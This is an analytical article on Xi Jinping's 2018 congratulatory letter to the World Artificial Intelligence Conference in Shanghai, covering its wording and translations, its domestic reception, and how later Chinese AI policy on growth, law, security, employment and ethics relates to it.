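# Xi Jinping's letter to the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference

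## What the letter said and what kind of document it was

On 17 September 2018 Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, sent a short congratulatory letter to the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Xi described AI as a new source of economic growth, said it raises new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government, and offered to develop the technology with other countries. The letter has no legal force, but officials in Shanghai began repeating it the same day. It shows in brief how the leadership talked about AI a year after adopting a national plan to lead the world in the field.

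The conference ran until 19 September. Its hosts were the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning agency), the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the Shanghai city government. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (SHEITC), the city's industry department, reported in *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that guests came from nearly 40 countries and regions and that more than 200 AI companies took part. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and China's premier since 2023, read the letter aloud at the opening ceremony, where Vice Premier Liu He also spoke.

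### The text and its translations

State media published the letter as a news report, in which Xinhua, the state news agency, mixed quotation with paraphrase. China Daily's *Xi Jinping sends letter congratulating the opening of the 2018 World AI Conference* (2018) carried the Chinese report beside an English translation, but that version lacks a sentence about China's own development. Wang Yan's *Build a Shanghai high ground and together make AI benefit humankind* (2018), published three days later in the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, quotes the missing sentence. The account below is based on these reports, not on a signed copy of the letter.

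Xi opened with congratulations and welcomed the delegates, heads of international bodies, scholars and entrepreneurs. He then wrote that a "new generation" of AI was rising around the world, had given economic and social development "new impetus" (xin dongneng, 新动能), and was deeply changing how people work and live.

In the next sentence, Xi wrote that countries need to deepen their cooperation and explore questions together to seize this opportunity and handle the new issues that AI raises in five areas, which are law, security, employment, ethics and government governance. Anquan (安全), translated here as "security", also means "safety", and the sentence doesn't make clear which Xi meant. Zhengfu zhili (政府治理), "government governance", refers to how government does its own work. The word for "issues", keti (课题), is what a researcher would call a topic or a project, so it is milder than "risk"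 or "threat". The list of areas ends with a word that usually means "and so on", which leaves room for others.

After raising the problems, Xi wrote that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, protect security and share results (共推发展、共护安全、共享成果). The three matching four-character phrases are easy to remember and repeat.

Xi then wrote that China was working towards "high-quality development", the leadership's phrase for growth driven by productivity and innovation instead of volume. He said AI would make the economy and society more "intelligent" and strengthen public services and city management. China would cooperate with other countries on technology exchange, data sharing and application markets, and would share the opportunities of the digital economy. Xi closed by asking the guests to discuss the conference theme, "A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence",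 to build consensus, and to make AI benefit humankind.

The English versions of the letter are less complete than the Chinese. SHEITC's is the fullest, though its English is rather awkward. Xinhua's English report, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) reposted as *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018), omits everything about what AI would do inside China. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018), a China Daily report, mentions public services but omits the fields of cooperation.

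| Passage in the letter | SHEITC | Xinhua, via CAE | He, China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-quality development" | kept | missing | missing |
| Public services and city management | kept | missing | kept |
| Fifth problem area | "government governance" | "governance" | "governance" |
| Technology exchange, data sharing, application markets | kept | kept | missing |
| Conference theme | kept | missing | missing |

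The shortening of "government governance" matters most. An English reader will probably take "ethics and governance" in a sentence about AI to mean rules for AI, which is not what the Chinese phrase means. Omitting the sentence on high-quality development also makes the letter look like a message to foreigners about cooperation, when a good part of it concerned growth and administration at home.

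### Congratulatory letters as a type

A congratulatory letter (hexin, 贺信) is a short formal message from a Chinese leader to an event. A senior official reads it out at the opening, and state media report it. The letter creates no duty for any ministry or company, provides no funding and sets no deadline. The National People's Congress passes laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues binding plans.

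Xi often sent such letters. Between April and November 2018 he sent at least six to gatherings on science or digital technology: a Digital China summit in April, a big data fair in Guiyang in May, the Smart China Expo in Chongqing in August, WAIC and a science literacy conference in Beijing on the same day in September, and the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. Having a senior official read the letter was also routine. Huang Kunming, the head of the party's publicity department, read the Wuzhen letter, according to China Daily's *Xi congratulates opening of fifth World Internet Conference* (2018). Liu He read Xi's letter to the 2019 Smart China Expo, according to CAE's *Chinese vice premier stresses promoting healthy development of intelligent industry* (2019). Both readers, like Li Qiang, sat on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of some 25 members.

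The letter put WAIC in the same class as several other large state-backed technology events, but no higher. Such a letter still helps a city and an industry, because lower officials can see that the centre approves of the event and its subject, and can safely repeat the letter's phrases in speeches, plans and requests for funds. USITO, a trade association of American technology companies in China, read it as this kind of approval and headed its summary *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018). Liu He also told the audience that the letter showed how much importance the leadership attached to AI. But central backing was already clear, because four central government bodies were hosting the conference. The letter added Xi's personal authority as general secretary.

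### Stock phrases and phrases about AI

Much of the wording was standard for Xi's congratulatory letters. On the same day, Xi wrote to the science literacy conference that a new technological revolution was deeply changing how humanity produces and lives, as reported in Xinhua's *President Xi Jinping sends a congratulatory letter to the World Conference on Science Literacy* (2018). The WAIC letter applies almost the same words to AI. In his letter to the Smart China Expo, he also wrote of "high-quality development" and promised international cooperation, according to China Daily's 23 August report, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Smart China Expo* (2018). In his 7 November letter to the World Internet Conference, he again wrote of new impetus for the economy and hoped that the gains would benefit people everywhere.

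The sentence on the five problem areas also follows a pattern found in Xi's letter to the big data fair four months earlier, in May 2018. He wrote then that seizing the opportunity of big data, and handling challenges in areas such as data security and cyberspace governance, required countries to deepen communication and cooperation. In both letters, Xi describes an opportunity to seize and difficulties to handle, and presents cooperation between countries as the way to do both. The May letter is included in *Selected important statements by General Secretary Xi Jinping on cybersecurity and informatization work since the 18th Party Congress* (2019), a collection of People's Daily texts compiled by the publicity department of Sichuan University.

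The three-part offer also has an earlier version. In a December 2017 letter to the World Internet Conference, Xi called for countries to advance development together, maintain security together, take part in governance together and share results together. The AI letter leaves out joint participation in governance. Whoever drafted it may simply have wanted a shorter line, but a reader who sees only the AI letter would not know that the established formula had included shared rule-making.

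Of these letters, only the AI letter names employment, law and ethics as matters that a technology puts in question. The big data letter names two difficulties, both about data and networks, and the World Internet Conference letter speaks of cybersecurity and cyberspace governance. The reports of the Smart China Expo and science literacy letters mention no difficulties. Only the AI letter refers to city management, which suits a conference that Shanghai was using to show off its own digital administration. The AI letter also omits the stock phrase "community of shared future", for humankind or for cyberspace, which appears in the other letters of that May, August, September and November. Wang's commentary in Wen Hui Bao put the phrase back in.

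### The 2017 plan behind the list

The list was specific to AI, but it was not new. In July 2017 the State Council had published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

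The plan also set a regulatory goal for each date. China was to have its first ethical norms and rules in some fields by 2020, a first body of AI laws and the capacity to assess and control security risks by 2025, and a more complete system of both by 2030. The plan warned that AI could change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, and invade privacy, with far-reaching effects on government management, economic security and social stability. These concerns cover all five areas Xi named fourteen months later.

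The plan is also much more detailed than the letter. It calls for research into civil and criminal liability for AI systems, a way to trace responsibility when something goes wrong, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and retraining for workers whose jobs change. Ministries and provinces had to carry it out. In his letter, Xi condensed this material into part of one sentence, presented it to an international audience, and added a call for cooperation. The plan is therefore a better place to start when looking for the origin of a later Chinese rule on AI ethics or security. The letter shows at most that the general secretary still thought these subjects worth naming in September 2018, six weeks before the Politburo held a study session on AI.

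### The reception in Shanghai

Li Qiang gave the first official response minutes after reading the letter, saying that Xi had "pointed out the direction" for the rapid and healthy development of AI. The next day, 18 September, Li met investors attending the conference and told them that Shanghai must carry out the spirit of the letter and build itself into a "high ground" for AI. He also promised better financial services and asked them to invest more in the city. That afternoon he toured the exhibition, repeated the line about direction, and named four aims: breakthroughs in core technology, early use of new results, thriving lead companies and an inflow of top talent. None of these aims concerns law, employment or ethics. Wen Hui Bao reported both events on its front page of 19 September 2018.

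Others followed quickly. The Xinmin Evening News, another Shanghai paper, collected reactions under a headline about the city studying and implementing the spirit of the letter, on the page that opens with *Improve the financial environment, boost AI development* (2018). The leaders of Xuhui, the district that hosted the conference, spoke of honour and mission and promised to carry out 22 AI policies the city had just issued. The police promised to use AI to make Shanghai orderly, safe and clean. A graduate student at Fudan University reported studying the letter carefully and feeling inspired.

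Wen Hui Bao printed more reactions on 20 September. Yang Xueshan, a Peking University professor and former vice minister of industry, said the letter set a clear direction and clear goals. The heads of the software company Zhuiyi and of Ping An Good Doctor, an online health service, both used Li's phrase about pointing out the direction. Liu Xianquan, a criminal law scholar at the East China University of Political Science and Law, was one of the few to make a substantive point. He said that AI would bring severe political, economic and social challenges, and that the state should write laws in advance to regulate whoever bears responsibility.

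Such praise is very weak evidence of what these people thought. Nobody in the two papers disagreed with any of the letter or pointed to anything missing from it, and nobody could be expected to in state-run newspapers. The praise also doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's plans. The 22 policies were the city's own, and Wen Hui Bao's issue of 17 September 2018, printed before the opening ceremony, already carried an editorial urging Shanghai to seize the strategic opportunity of AI.

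Within three days, company executives had picked up the phrase "pointed out the direction" from Li's speech. The coverage also shows which parts of the letter people found useful. Legal scholars focused on the five problem areas and businesses on growth, while Wang used the sentence on city management in a commentary to argue that Shanghai was the natural home for the conference.

### Tying later documents to the letter

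Chinese leaders and ministries have repeatedly discussed growth from AI, its risks and international cooperation since 2018. But the letter shares its phrases with other letters and its list with the 2017 plan, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that the letter influenced later statements. It helps to sort the evidence into three grades.

The strongest evidence of a connection to the letter is a citation, where the speaker or author names it, as Li did on 18 September 2018 when calling on Shanghai to carry out its spirit. A citation proves that the author had the letter in mind and wanted the reader to know it, but not that the author would have acted differently without it.

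Shared wording is weaker evidence. In September 2025 Xi wrote that AI was "profoundly transforming human production and lifestyles", in a message the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025). The WAIC letter contains a very similar phrase, but Xi also used it about technology in general on the same day in 2018, so both letters may draw on stock wording. A match with rarer wording, such as the exact form of the three-part offer, would be stronger evidence.

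A shared subject is the weakest grade of link between a later document and the 2018 letter. In *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (2024), which the same ministry published, Xi called AI an important driving force of a new technological revolution. The WAIC letter also treats AI as a driver of growth, but a Chinese leader writing to any AI fair would probably say the same, even if the 2018 letter had never existed.

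## AI as a source of economic growth

In the letter, Xi presented AI as a new impetus for the economy, a means to high-quality development, and a tool for public services and city management. He gave no figures or dates and named no industries.

The Chinese word for "impetus", dongneng, literally means "kinetic energy". Chinese officials use it for whatever drives growth, and often speak of replacing old drivers, such as heavy industry and construction, with new ones. China Daily translates it as "impetus" and SHEITC as "energy", while translations of Xi's later remarks use "drivers" or "driving forces", so English readers can easily miss how often the word recurs.

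Xi did not explain in the letter how AI would bring about high-quality development. He did so six weeks later, when he told the Politburo that China had left a stage of high-speed growth and that AI should raise "the productivity of all factors", meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. On this account, AI lets a country keep growing without adding ever more workers, factories and roads.

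The letter is entirely about gains from AI that countries can share. If AI makes hospitals or factories more productive, every country can benefit at once, whereas when states compete over a technology, one can lead only if others are behind. Xi named no rival, did not mention dependence on foreign technology and set no goal of leading the world, although China's 2017 AI plan had already set that goal.

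The leadership was also thinking about competition that day. While in Shanghai for the opening, Liu He visited technology companies and met entrepreneurs and researchers. Wen Hui Bao reported on 19 September that he called the capacity to innovate a key factor in national strength and international competitiveness and, in the same sentence, an important support for high-quality development. Liu was talking about science and technology in general, but he clearly saw competitiveness and development as compatible goals.

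### The Politburo study session

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, the party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and the general secretary sets the official position. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is many times longer than the letter.

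Xi told the Politburo that developing AI faster was "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technology competition. He wanted China to be among the leaders in AI theory, to take the lead in core technologies, and to have them "firmly grasped in our own hands". He compared AI to a "lead goose" (头雁) because advances in AI drive progress in other technologies and industries.

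Much of the rest develops the letter's ideas. Xi said AI should provide "new drivers for high-quality development", combining phrases from two separate sentences of the letter. He wanted AI used in education, medicine, housing, transport and care for elderly and disabled people. He also asked for AI systems to support government decisions, better prediction of what the public needs, and smart cities, expanding on the letter's few words about public services and city management. His call for AI in public security has no counterpart in the letter. Xinhua's account of the session contains no offer to cooperate with other countries.

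### Was the letter the outward face of a competitive strategy?

A sceptic could conclude that Xi told foreigners about shared growth and told his own officials about the real aim. The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese leaders state their priorities more frankly to their own officials than to foreigners.
2. Xi meant the letter for foreigners and his remarks at the study session for officials.
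3. To the officials, Xi described AI as a means of winning a competition.
4. The leadership already had this aim in September, so Xi left it out of the letter on purpose.

There is good evidence that the competitive aim came first. In the spring of 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American parts. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", as Kristy Loke recounts in her contribution to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But this doesn't show that Xi left the aim out of his letter to hide it, since a short letter welcoming foreign guests is an unlikely place to discuss outcompeting them.

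Xinhua's report on the study session was also public messaging, aimed mainly at a domestic audience, so it contrasts less sharply with the letter than a frank internal speech would. Chinese media covered the session prominently, and anyone who read Chinese could compare the two texts. DigiChina's editors note that official media gave considerably less detail in English, which suggests some tailoring for foreigners. They also quote the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that leaders use these sessions to send signals to lower officials and improve their own image. Xi didn't write the letter only for foreigners either, since part of it is about China itself.

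The sceptic's third premise is true but leaves out half of what Xi said. In the passage where he spoke of gaining the initiative, he also called AI a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. The two texts are compatible because a government can want AI to make its economy more productive, sell AI products abroad, and still refuse to depend on a rival for chips. Loke describes Chinese policy since the ZTE case roughly as making core technologies at home while keeping links to innovation abroad.

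The two aims would conflict if China had to choose between sharing an advanced technology and keeping it as an advantage, and Xi did not say in either text what he would do then. The texts show that competition was part of China's AI policy in 2018, but someone who read only the letter would miss it. They don't explain why Xi or his drafters left competition out of the letter. Budgets, purchasing rules and export decisions would be better evidence than either text of how much weight the leadership gave to each aim.

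### Who used the growth passage

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited the letter in a lecture to the standing committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual meetings. He opened with Xi's sentence on making the economy, public services and city management more intelligent. DigiChina published the lecture in English in November 2018 as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan did not mention the Politburo session, so he may have spoken before it took place.

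After this opening, Tan spent much of the lecture on how far behind China was. By his count, China had 248 high-quality papers at the frontier of AI, compared with 1,325 for the United States, and just over 50,000 AI professionals, compared with more than 850,000. No Chinese company was in the top ten in a ranking of AI chip firms. He concluded from the ZTE ban that China needed an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem, with its own chips, software platforms and basic theory.

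Tan also made the letter's claim about growth more specific. He cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI would raise China's labour productivity by 27% by 2035, and said that an "intelligence dividend" could make up for the country's shrinking supply of workers. But he warned of a bubble, because local governments and investors had rushed into AI after a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

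Tan plainly saw no contradiction between the letter and a programme for catching up with the United States. This supports the view that the two aims are compatible, at least as a senior scientist understood policy at the time. But it is only weak evidence of Xi's own intentions, and Tan had a reason to stress the gap with the United States because he was asking for a new national centre for basic AI research.

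In a commentary in Wen Hui Bao, Wang used the same sentence to make the case for Shanghai. Wang reasoned that China's largest economic centre had to innovate and that a city of its size needed better services, and cited its existing programmes, including its 2017 AI policy, as proof that it was ready. Wang also mentioned strengthening China's capacity for independent innovation, an aim that does not appear in the letter.

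### Shanghai's AI policies

Chinese officials often begin policy documents by naming the instructions they are carrying out, so a citation of Xi's letter in such a document would be stronger evidence of its influence than one in a lecture or newspaper. Shanghai's policy documents are the most likely to cite it.

The 22 measures that Shanghai announced at the 2018 conference covered talent, data and capital, according to *Shanghai Brings In New Measures to Boost AI Development* (Ren, 2018). The city offered major projects up to 100 million yuan each and promised companies access to data on education, health care and tourism. It also announced a fund of about 100 billion yuan, according to *Shanghai to launch US$14.6b fund for AI industry* (Shine, 2018). The timing suggests that the letter did not influence these plans. The city unveiled the package as the conference opened, and officials had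 already described the fund, according to an earlier report, *AI to generate US$15b in 2-3 years* (Shine, 2018).

In 2019, Shanghai set up an AI investment fund with an initial target of 10 billion yuan, a tenth of the sum announced in 2018. It also promised to pay 30% of the investment in key projects, up to 20 million yuan each, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019).

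By then, officials had begun to cite other statements by Xi. In July 2019 the city government opened its plan for a 15.7-square-kilometre AI zone at Maqiao by citing Xi's instructions on speeding up the development of new-generation AI. Those instructions could include the letter, but the phrase is closer to Xi's language at the study session, where he spoke repeatedly of "accelerating" AI. In August 2019 Li Qiang, who had told investors to carry out the spirit of the letter, instead cited a speech Xi had given in Shanghai, according to SHEITC's *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019).

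SHEITC's AI industry plan for 2021–2025, issued in December 2021, cites two of Xi's speeches but not the letter, which SHEITC had helped publicise. It does borrow language from the October 2018 study session. The "lead goose" image appears in the first line of the covering notice and again in the plan, which also urges researchers to venture into "no man's land", as Xi had. The plan aims for an AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025, with growth of at least 12% a year and 300,000 AI workers.

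Officials in Xuhui district also used the goose metaphor in their plan for the same five years. They boasted of hosting the 2018 conference but did not mention Xi's letter to it. They wrote that AI competition between China and the United States had become more pronounced, and that they wanted to seize the industry's commanding heights.

City documents after 2021 have still weaker links to the letter. The first article of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) links AI to the economy, people's lives and urban governance. The letter has a similar list, but the two texts share only a subject. Later policies, such as SHEITC's *Measures to Promote Innovation in Large AI Models* (2023), refer in their opening clauses to national strategy or to the 2022 regulation. Starting with a city-wide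 plan in December 2024, officials also cited the national "AI Plus" policy.

These newer policies are much more concrete than anything in 2018. In the 2024 plan, the city aimed to have more than 100 exaflops of AI computing power by the end of 2025, one exaflop being a billion billion calculations per second. SHEITC's *Implementation Opinions on the Intelligent Computing Cloud Industry* (2025) sets a target of 200 exaflops by 2027, with over 70% of it "independent and controllable", the same phrase that Tan had used. In July 2025, SHEITC offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing, 300 million for using large AI models and 100 million for buying training data. The subsidies serve both growth and self-reliance, because they help companies with the cost of using AI and cover up to 10% of the cost of building computing facilities based on domestic technology.

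Shanghai's AI industry grew quickly after the letter. Its larger companies had a combined output of 305.68 billion yuan in 2021, 2.28 times the 2018 figure, according to Invest in China's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*. That implies an output of about 134 billion yuan in 2018. Subsidies, data and a national boom in AI are all more plausible causes of the growth than Xi's congratulatory letter.

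### From the letter to AI Plus

Nationally, too, later language about growth is closer to the Politburo's October 2018 study session than to the WAIC letter. In June 2024 Xi wrote to the World Intelligence Expo in Tianjin that AI would provide "new driving forces for high-quality development", in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' translation. He had said almost exactly this at the study session. His description of AI as an important driving force of a new technological revolution also appears in the report of that session but not in the WAIC letter. The wording of the 2024 letter therefore probably did not come from the WAIC letter.

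In 2024 Xi added "new quality productive forces" (xinzhi shengchanli, 新质生产力), a phrase he had introduced in 2023 for advanced industries that raise productivity through technology. He also wrote of combining AI with the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services as opposed to finance. He no longer mentioned public services or city management.

The idea of AI as a source of growth returned in AI Plus, a policy to spread AI through the whole economy. Li Qiang launched it as premier in March 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines in August 2025. These cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Xi's letter had no such targets, and predicted benefits without saying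 how widely people would need to use AI to get them. The guidelines share their subject with the letter and some of their wording with the study session, which also described an "intelligent economy" built on cooperation between humans and machines.

In October 2025, the party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that included AI Plus. In a single sentence, the committee called for AI to support industry, culture, public welfare and social governance, and for China to seize the commanding heights in applying AI. Xi had addressed these themes separately in 2018, writing about AI's public benefits in a letter to an international conference and discussing the race for high ground in a speech to the Politburo.

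## The five problem areas: law, security, employment, ethics and government

Xi named the five problem areas in one sentence of the letter and did not describe the issues in any of them. By "employment", for example, he could have meant that machines would take people's jobs, that workers lacked the skills for new ones, or both. He also did not propose any rules, a deadline or a body to work on the issues, or say which issues needed an international answer.

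### Two terms that are hard to translate

Anquan has at least three meanings in Chinese writing about AI. It can mean safety from accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian it failed to detect. It can mean national security, which includes protection from military threats and from dependence on foreign technology. It can also mean public order, which is mostly the responsibility of the police.

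The rest of the letter clarifies the meaning of anquan only a little. Xi offered to protect it jointly with other countries, which fits shared dangers such as accidents and crime better than rivalry between states. People at the conference used the idea broadly. On 18 September, experts from industry and universities issued the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, whose English title translates anquan as both "safe" and "secure". *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports that the initiative covered privacy, fair algorithms and military misuse, while a manager at the technology company Tencent talked about catching fraudsters. Six weeks later, Xi told the Politburo to protect national security and also to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", so he had at least two of the meanings in mind by then. "Security" is a reasonable translation, as long as the reader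 doesn't take it to mean national security alone.

The meaning of "government governance" is clearer. Chinese officials have a separate phrase for the governance of AI (rengong zhineng zhili, 人工智能治理), and Xi did not use it. The phrase he did use usually refers to how the government does its work. For example, the business news outlet Yicai reported in *Closely watching AI's effect on employment* (2026) that AI had helped China to "raise the level of government governance", which can only mean that AI helps the government do its work better. The phrase can cover rules for AI, since regulating AI companies is part of the government's work, but they are not its main subject.

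Most other English reports dropped only the word "government" from the list. Global Legal Post's *China calls for global collaboraton on AI ethics and law* changed it more, quoting Xi as listing "legislation, security, employment and governance". This version omits ethics and replaces "law" with "legislation", so Xi seems to be asking for new AI laws and AI governance. He may have wanted both, but he did not ask for either in the letter.

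### Facial recognition as a test case

Xi praised AI for improving city management and listed government among the areas where AI raises new issues. This leaves open whether he saw state surveillance as one of those issues. A city that connects its street cameras to facial recognition software can use them to look for a missing child or to follow a critic of the government.

The answer depends partly on what anquan and "government governance" mean. If anquan means public order, the cameras are a solution rather than a problem. If it includes data security, a leaked database of faces is a problem, but the remedy is to guard the database better, not to stop filming people. Government governance could in principle include limits on the police, but the phrase usually concerns how capable and efficient the state is. Law and ethics could cover privacy, but Xi did not mention it, although the 2017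 AI plan had.

Statements by officials and experts around that time also suggest that Xi was not thinking of limits on surveillance. The 2017 plan called for police equipment that identifies people by their biometric features, and Xi asked the Politburo for more AI in public security. At a conference forum on 18 September, Wu Zhiqiang, a city planner and vice president of Tongji University, described a public square he was preparing to build. It would record visitors' basic characteristics and whether they had been there before, then adjust the planting, play equipment or music to suit the crowd. He said that "you know the city" would become "the city knows you". The report in Wen Hui Bao does not mention whether visitors would have to agree to this.

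Nothing in the letter suggests that Xi saw state surveillance as a problem. The setting makes it unlikely that he did, but his wording is too vague to rule it out.

Chinese lawmakers later treated facial recognition as a problem, mainly when businesses use it. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and with clear signs. Under rules in force since June 2025, a business may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work as well. These provisions give people some protection against shops, hotels and landlords, but much less against the police, because the law accepts public security as a reason to use the equipment.

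### Law

Liu Xianquan, the criminal law scholar who told Wen Hui Bao that the state should write laws in advance, set out his views in an article published in Japanese translation as *Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of artificial intelligence* (2021). Liu argued that present-day AI has no will of its own and so cannot commit a crime. In his view, someone who designs a robot to commit crimes is guilty, and so is a user who knows what it is for. A careless designer is liable for negligence, and Liu wanted designers to have a stricter duty of care than ordinary users. He thought nobody should be punished for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Although he wanted early legislation, he did not want heavy regulation, and thought AI laws should encourage the technology first and restrict it second.

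Liu opened the article by citing the 2017 plan and Xi's October 2018 remarks to the Politburo rather than the letter he had praised in September. His notes show that on 3 December 2018 he looked up the report of the Politburo session, so within three months of praising the letter he had found a more useful statement by Xi to cite.

Citations of the letter by other Chinese legal scholars are hard to find, although many of them were working on the subject. *The High-Level Seminar on AI and Rule of Law* (Cui, 2020) records that the Shanghai Law Society led a seminar on AI and the rule of law during the 2018 conference. A year later, the conference's law forum issued the *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2019). The unsigned guidelines cover algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability, but do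 not mention Xi's letter to the previous year's conference. Tan did cite the letter to national legislators in 2018, but he quoted the sentence about growth.

Since then, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued a series of binding rules jointly with other ministries. Each set deals with one kind of service:

| Subject | In force from | Most relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
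| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Users can switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Providers must label content that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services able to sway public opinion need a security assessment |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Files must carry a hidden label, and often a visible one |

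In the opening article of each set of rules, the regulators name the laws or earlier rules that the set is based on, such as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. They do not name Xi's letter. The rules and the letter therefore share only a subject, which is the weakest of the three grades of link.

China still has no general AI law as of December 2026. A research team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial draft in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The State Council then planned to send its own draft to the legislature in 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI but lists no AI bill, according to the translation in China IP Law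 Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised to speed up a basic AI law, the magazine Caixin reported in *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Three days later the legislature's standing committee closed its session without passing an AI law, though it passed laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and water, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

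Despite the delay, most academics now favour faster legislation but disagree about its aims, structure and rules, according to the editors' introduction to *AI law: necessity and feasibility* (2024), a discussion among eight legal scholars including Yang Jianjun. In the meantime, the authorities can regulate each new kind of service separately, which is quicker but leaves gaps. In *Research on AI crime and China's countermeasures* (2025), Gao Jianxin and colleagues at the Beijing police found that existing law did not fully cover crimes committed with AI. Liu had asked for laws that would settle such questions before the harm occurred.

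### Security and the loss of human control

The security assessments for generative AI mainly cover the content AI systems produce for the public. The legislature took a broader approach in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that the draft added provisions on the "safe and sound development" of AI. The amended law took effect in January 2026, and one of its articles commits the state both to strengthening the monitoring of AI risks and to supporting AI research.

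Xi did not mention in the letter that people might lose control of advanced AI, but others at the conference did. The Shanghai initiative of 18 September called for risk assessment and oversight of machines that improve or copy themselves. The 2019 guidelines from the conference's law forum warned that algorithms which even their developers cannot explain could lead to "a loss of control over technology". Neither document stated government policy.

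It is hard to say when officials took up this concern, because they had used the word "controllable" (kekong, 可控) for years. In "independent and controllable", it means that China, rather than a foreign supplier, controls the technology. In "safe, reliable and controllable", it means that a system does what its operators want. Neither use shows that the speaker was thinking of an AI system escaping human control altogether.

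In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns about superhuman AI. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee listed AI escaping human control as a risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework. By July 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" in *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), its coverage of Xi's conference speech.

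MIRI also quotes The Economist, which reported that a party meeting in July 2024 had called for monitoring AI safety. The magazine took this as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans. That reading is less certain, because the party's text again uses the word anquan, which could equally refer to cybersecurity or public order.

MIRI dates China's willingness to discuss AI governance with other countries from at least 2017, citing the 2017 plan. It does not include the 2018 letter in its list of signals. MIRI was looking for evidence that China would cooperate on AI risk, so it had good reason to include the letter if it knew of it and thought it important.

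### Employment

The China Development Research Foundation (2018), a body close to the State Council, published a report on AI and the labour market in August 2018, before Xi wrote the letter. The report warned that AI could replace or badly disrupt millions of jobs while creating millions of others. Workers who could not learn new skills might be underemployed, and inequality could grow. The foundation wanted more spending on vocational education and social security before this happened. The 2019 conference guidelines went further and proposed legal supervision of industries that replace workers with AI.

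National policy on AI and employment developed slowly. In the AI Plus guidelines of August 2025, the State Council called for assessing the employment risks of AI applications and steering innovation towards uses that create jobs. Shortly before 3 November 2026, its General Office issued opinions on making AI development "employment-friendly". According to Yicai, the opinions call for reducing the extent to which AI replaces workers and for using AI to create jobs and improve existing ones.

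On 3 November Wang Ruomeng added some detail, which the newspaper National Business Daily reported in *How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?* (2026). The article lists better monitoring and early warning of job losses, a social security system adapted to new kinds of work, and official recognition for occupations such as model trainer and data annotator. These are promises and instructions to officials, so a worker who loses a job to AI cannot use them to claim compensation.

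Xi's letter and these measures have only their subject in common. The General Office's opinions came eight years after the letter, and AI systems had become far more capable by then. That change explains the new policy much better than one word in the 2018 letter does.

### Ethics

China published its first national principles for AI on 17 June 2019, nine months after the letter. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) attributes them to a national expert committee on AI governance. There are eight principles, none of them binding. The most relevant to Xi's list is probably "shared responsibility", under which developers, users and others should each know what they are responsible for, and users should learn of possible risks in advance. Other principles call for protecting privacy, reducing discrimination and helping vulnerable groups adapt to AI.

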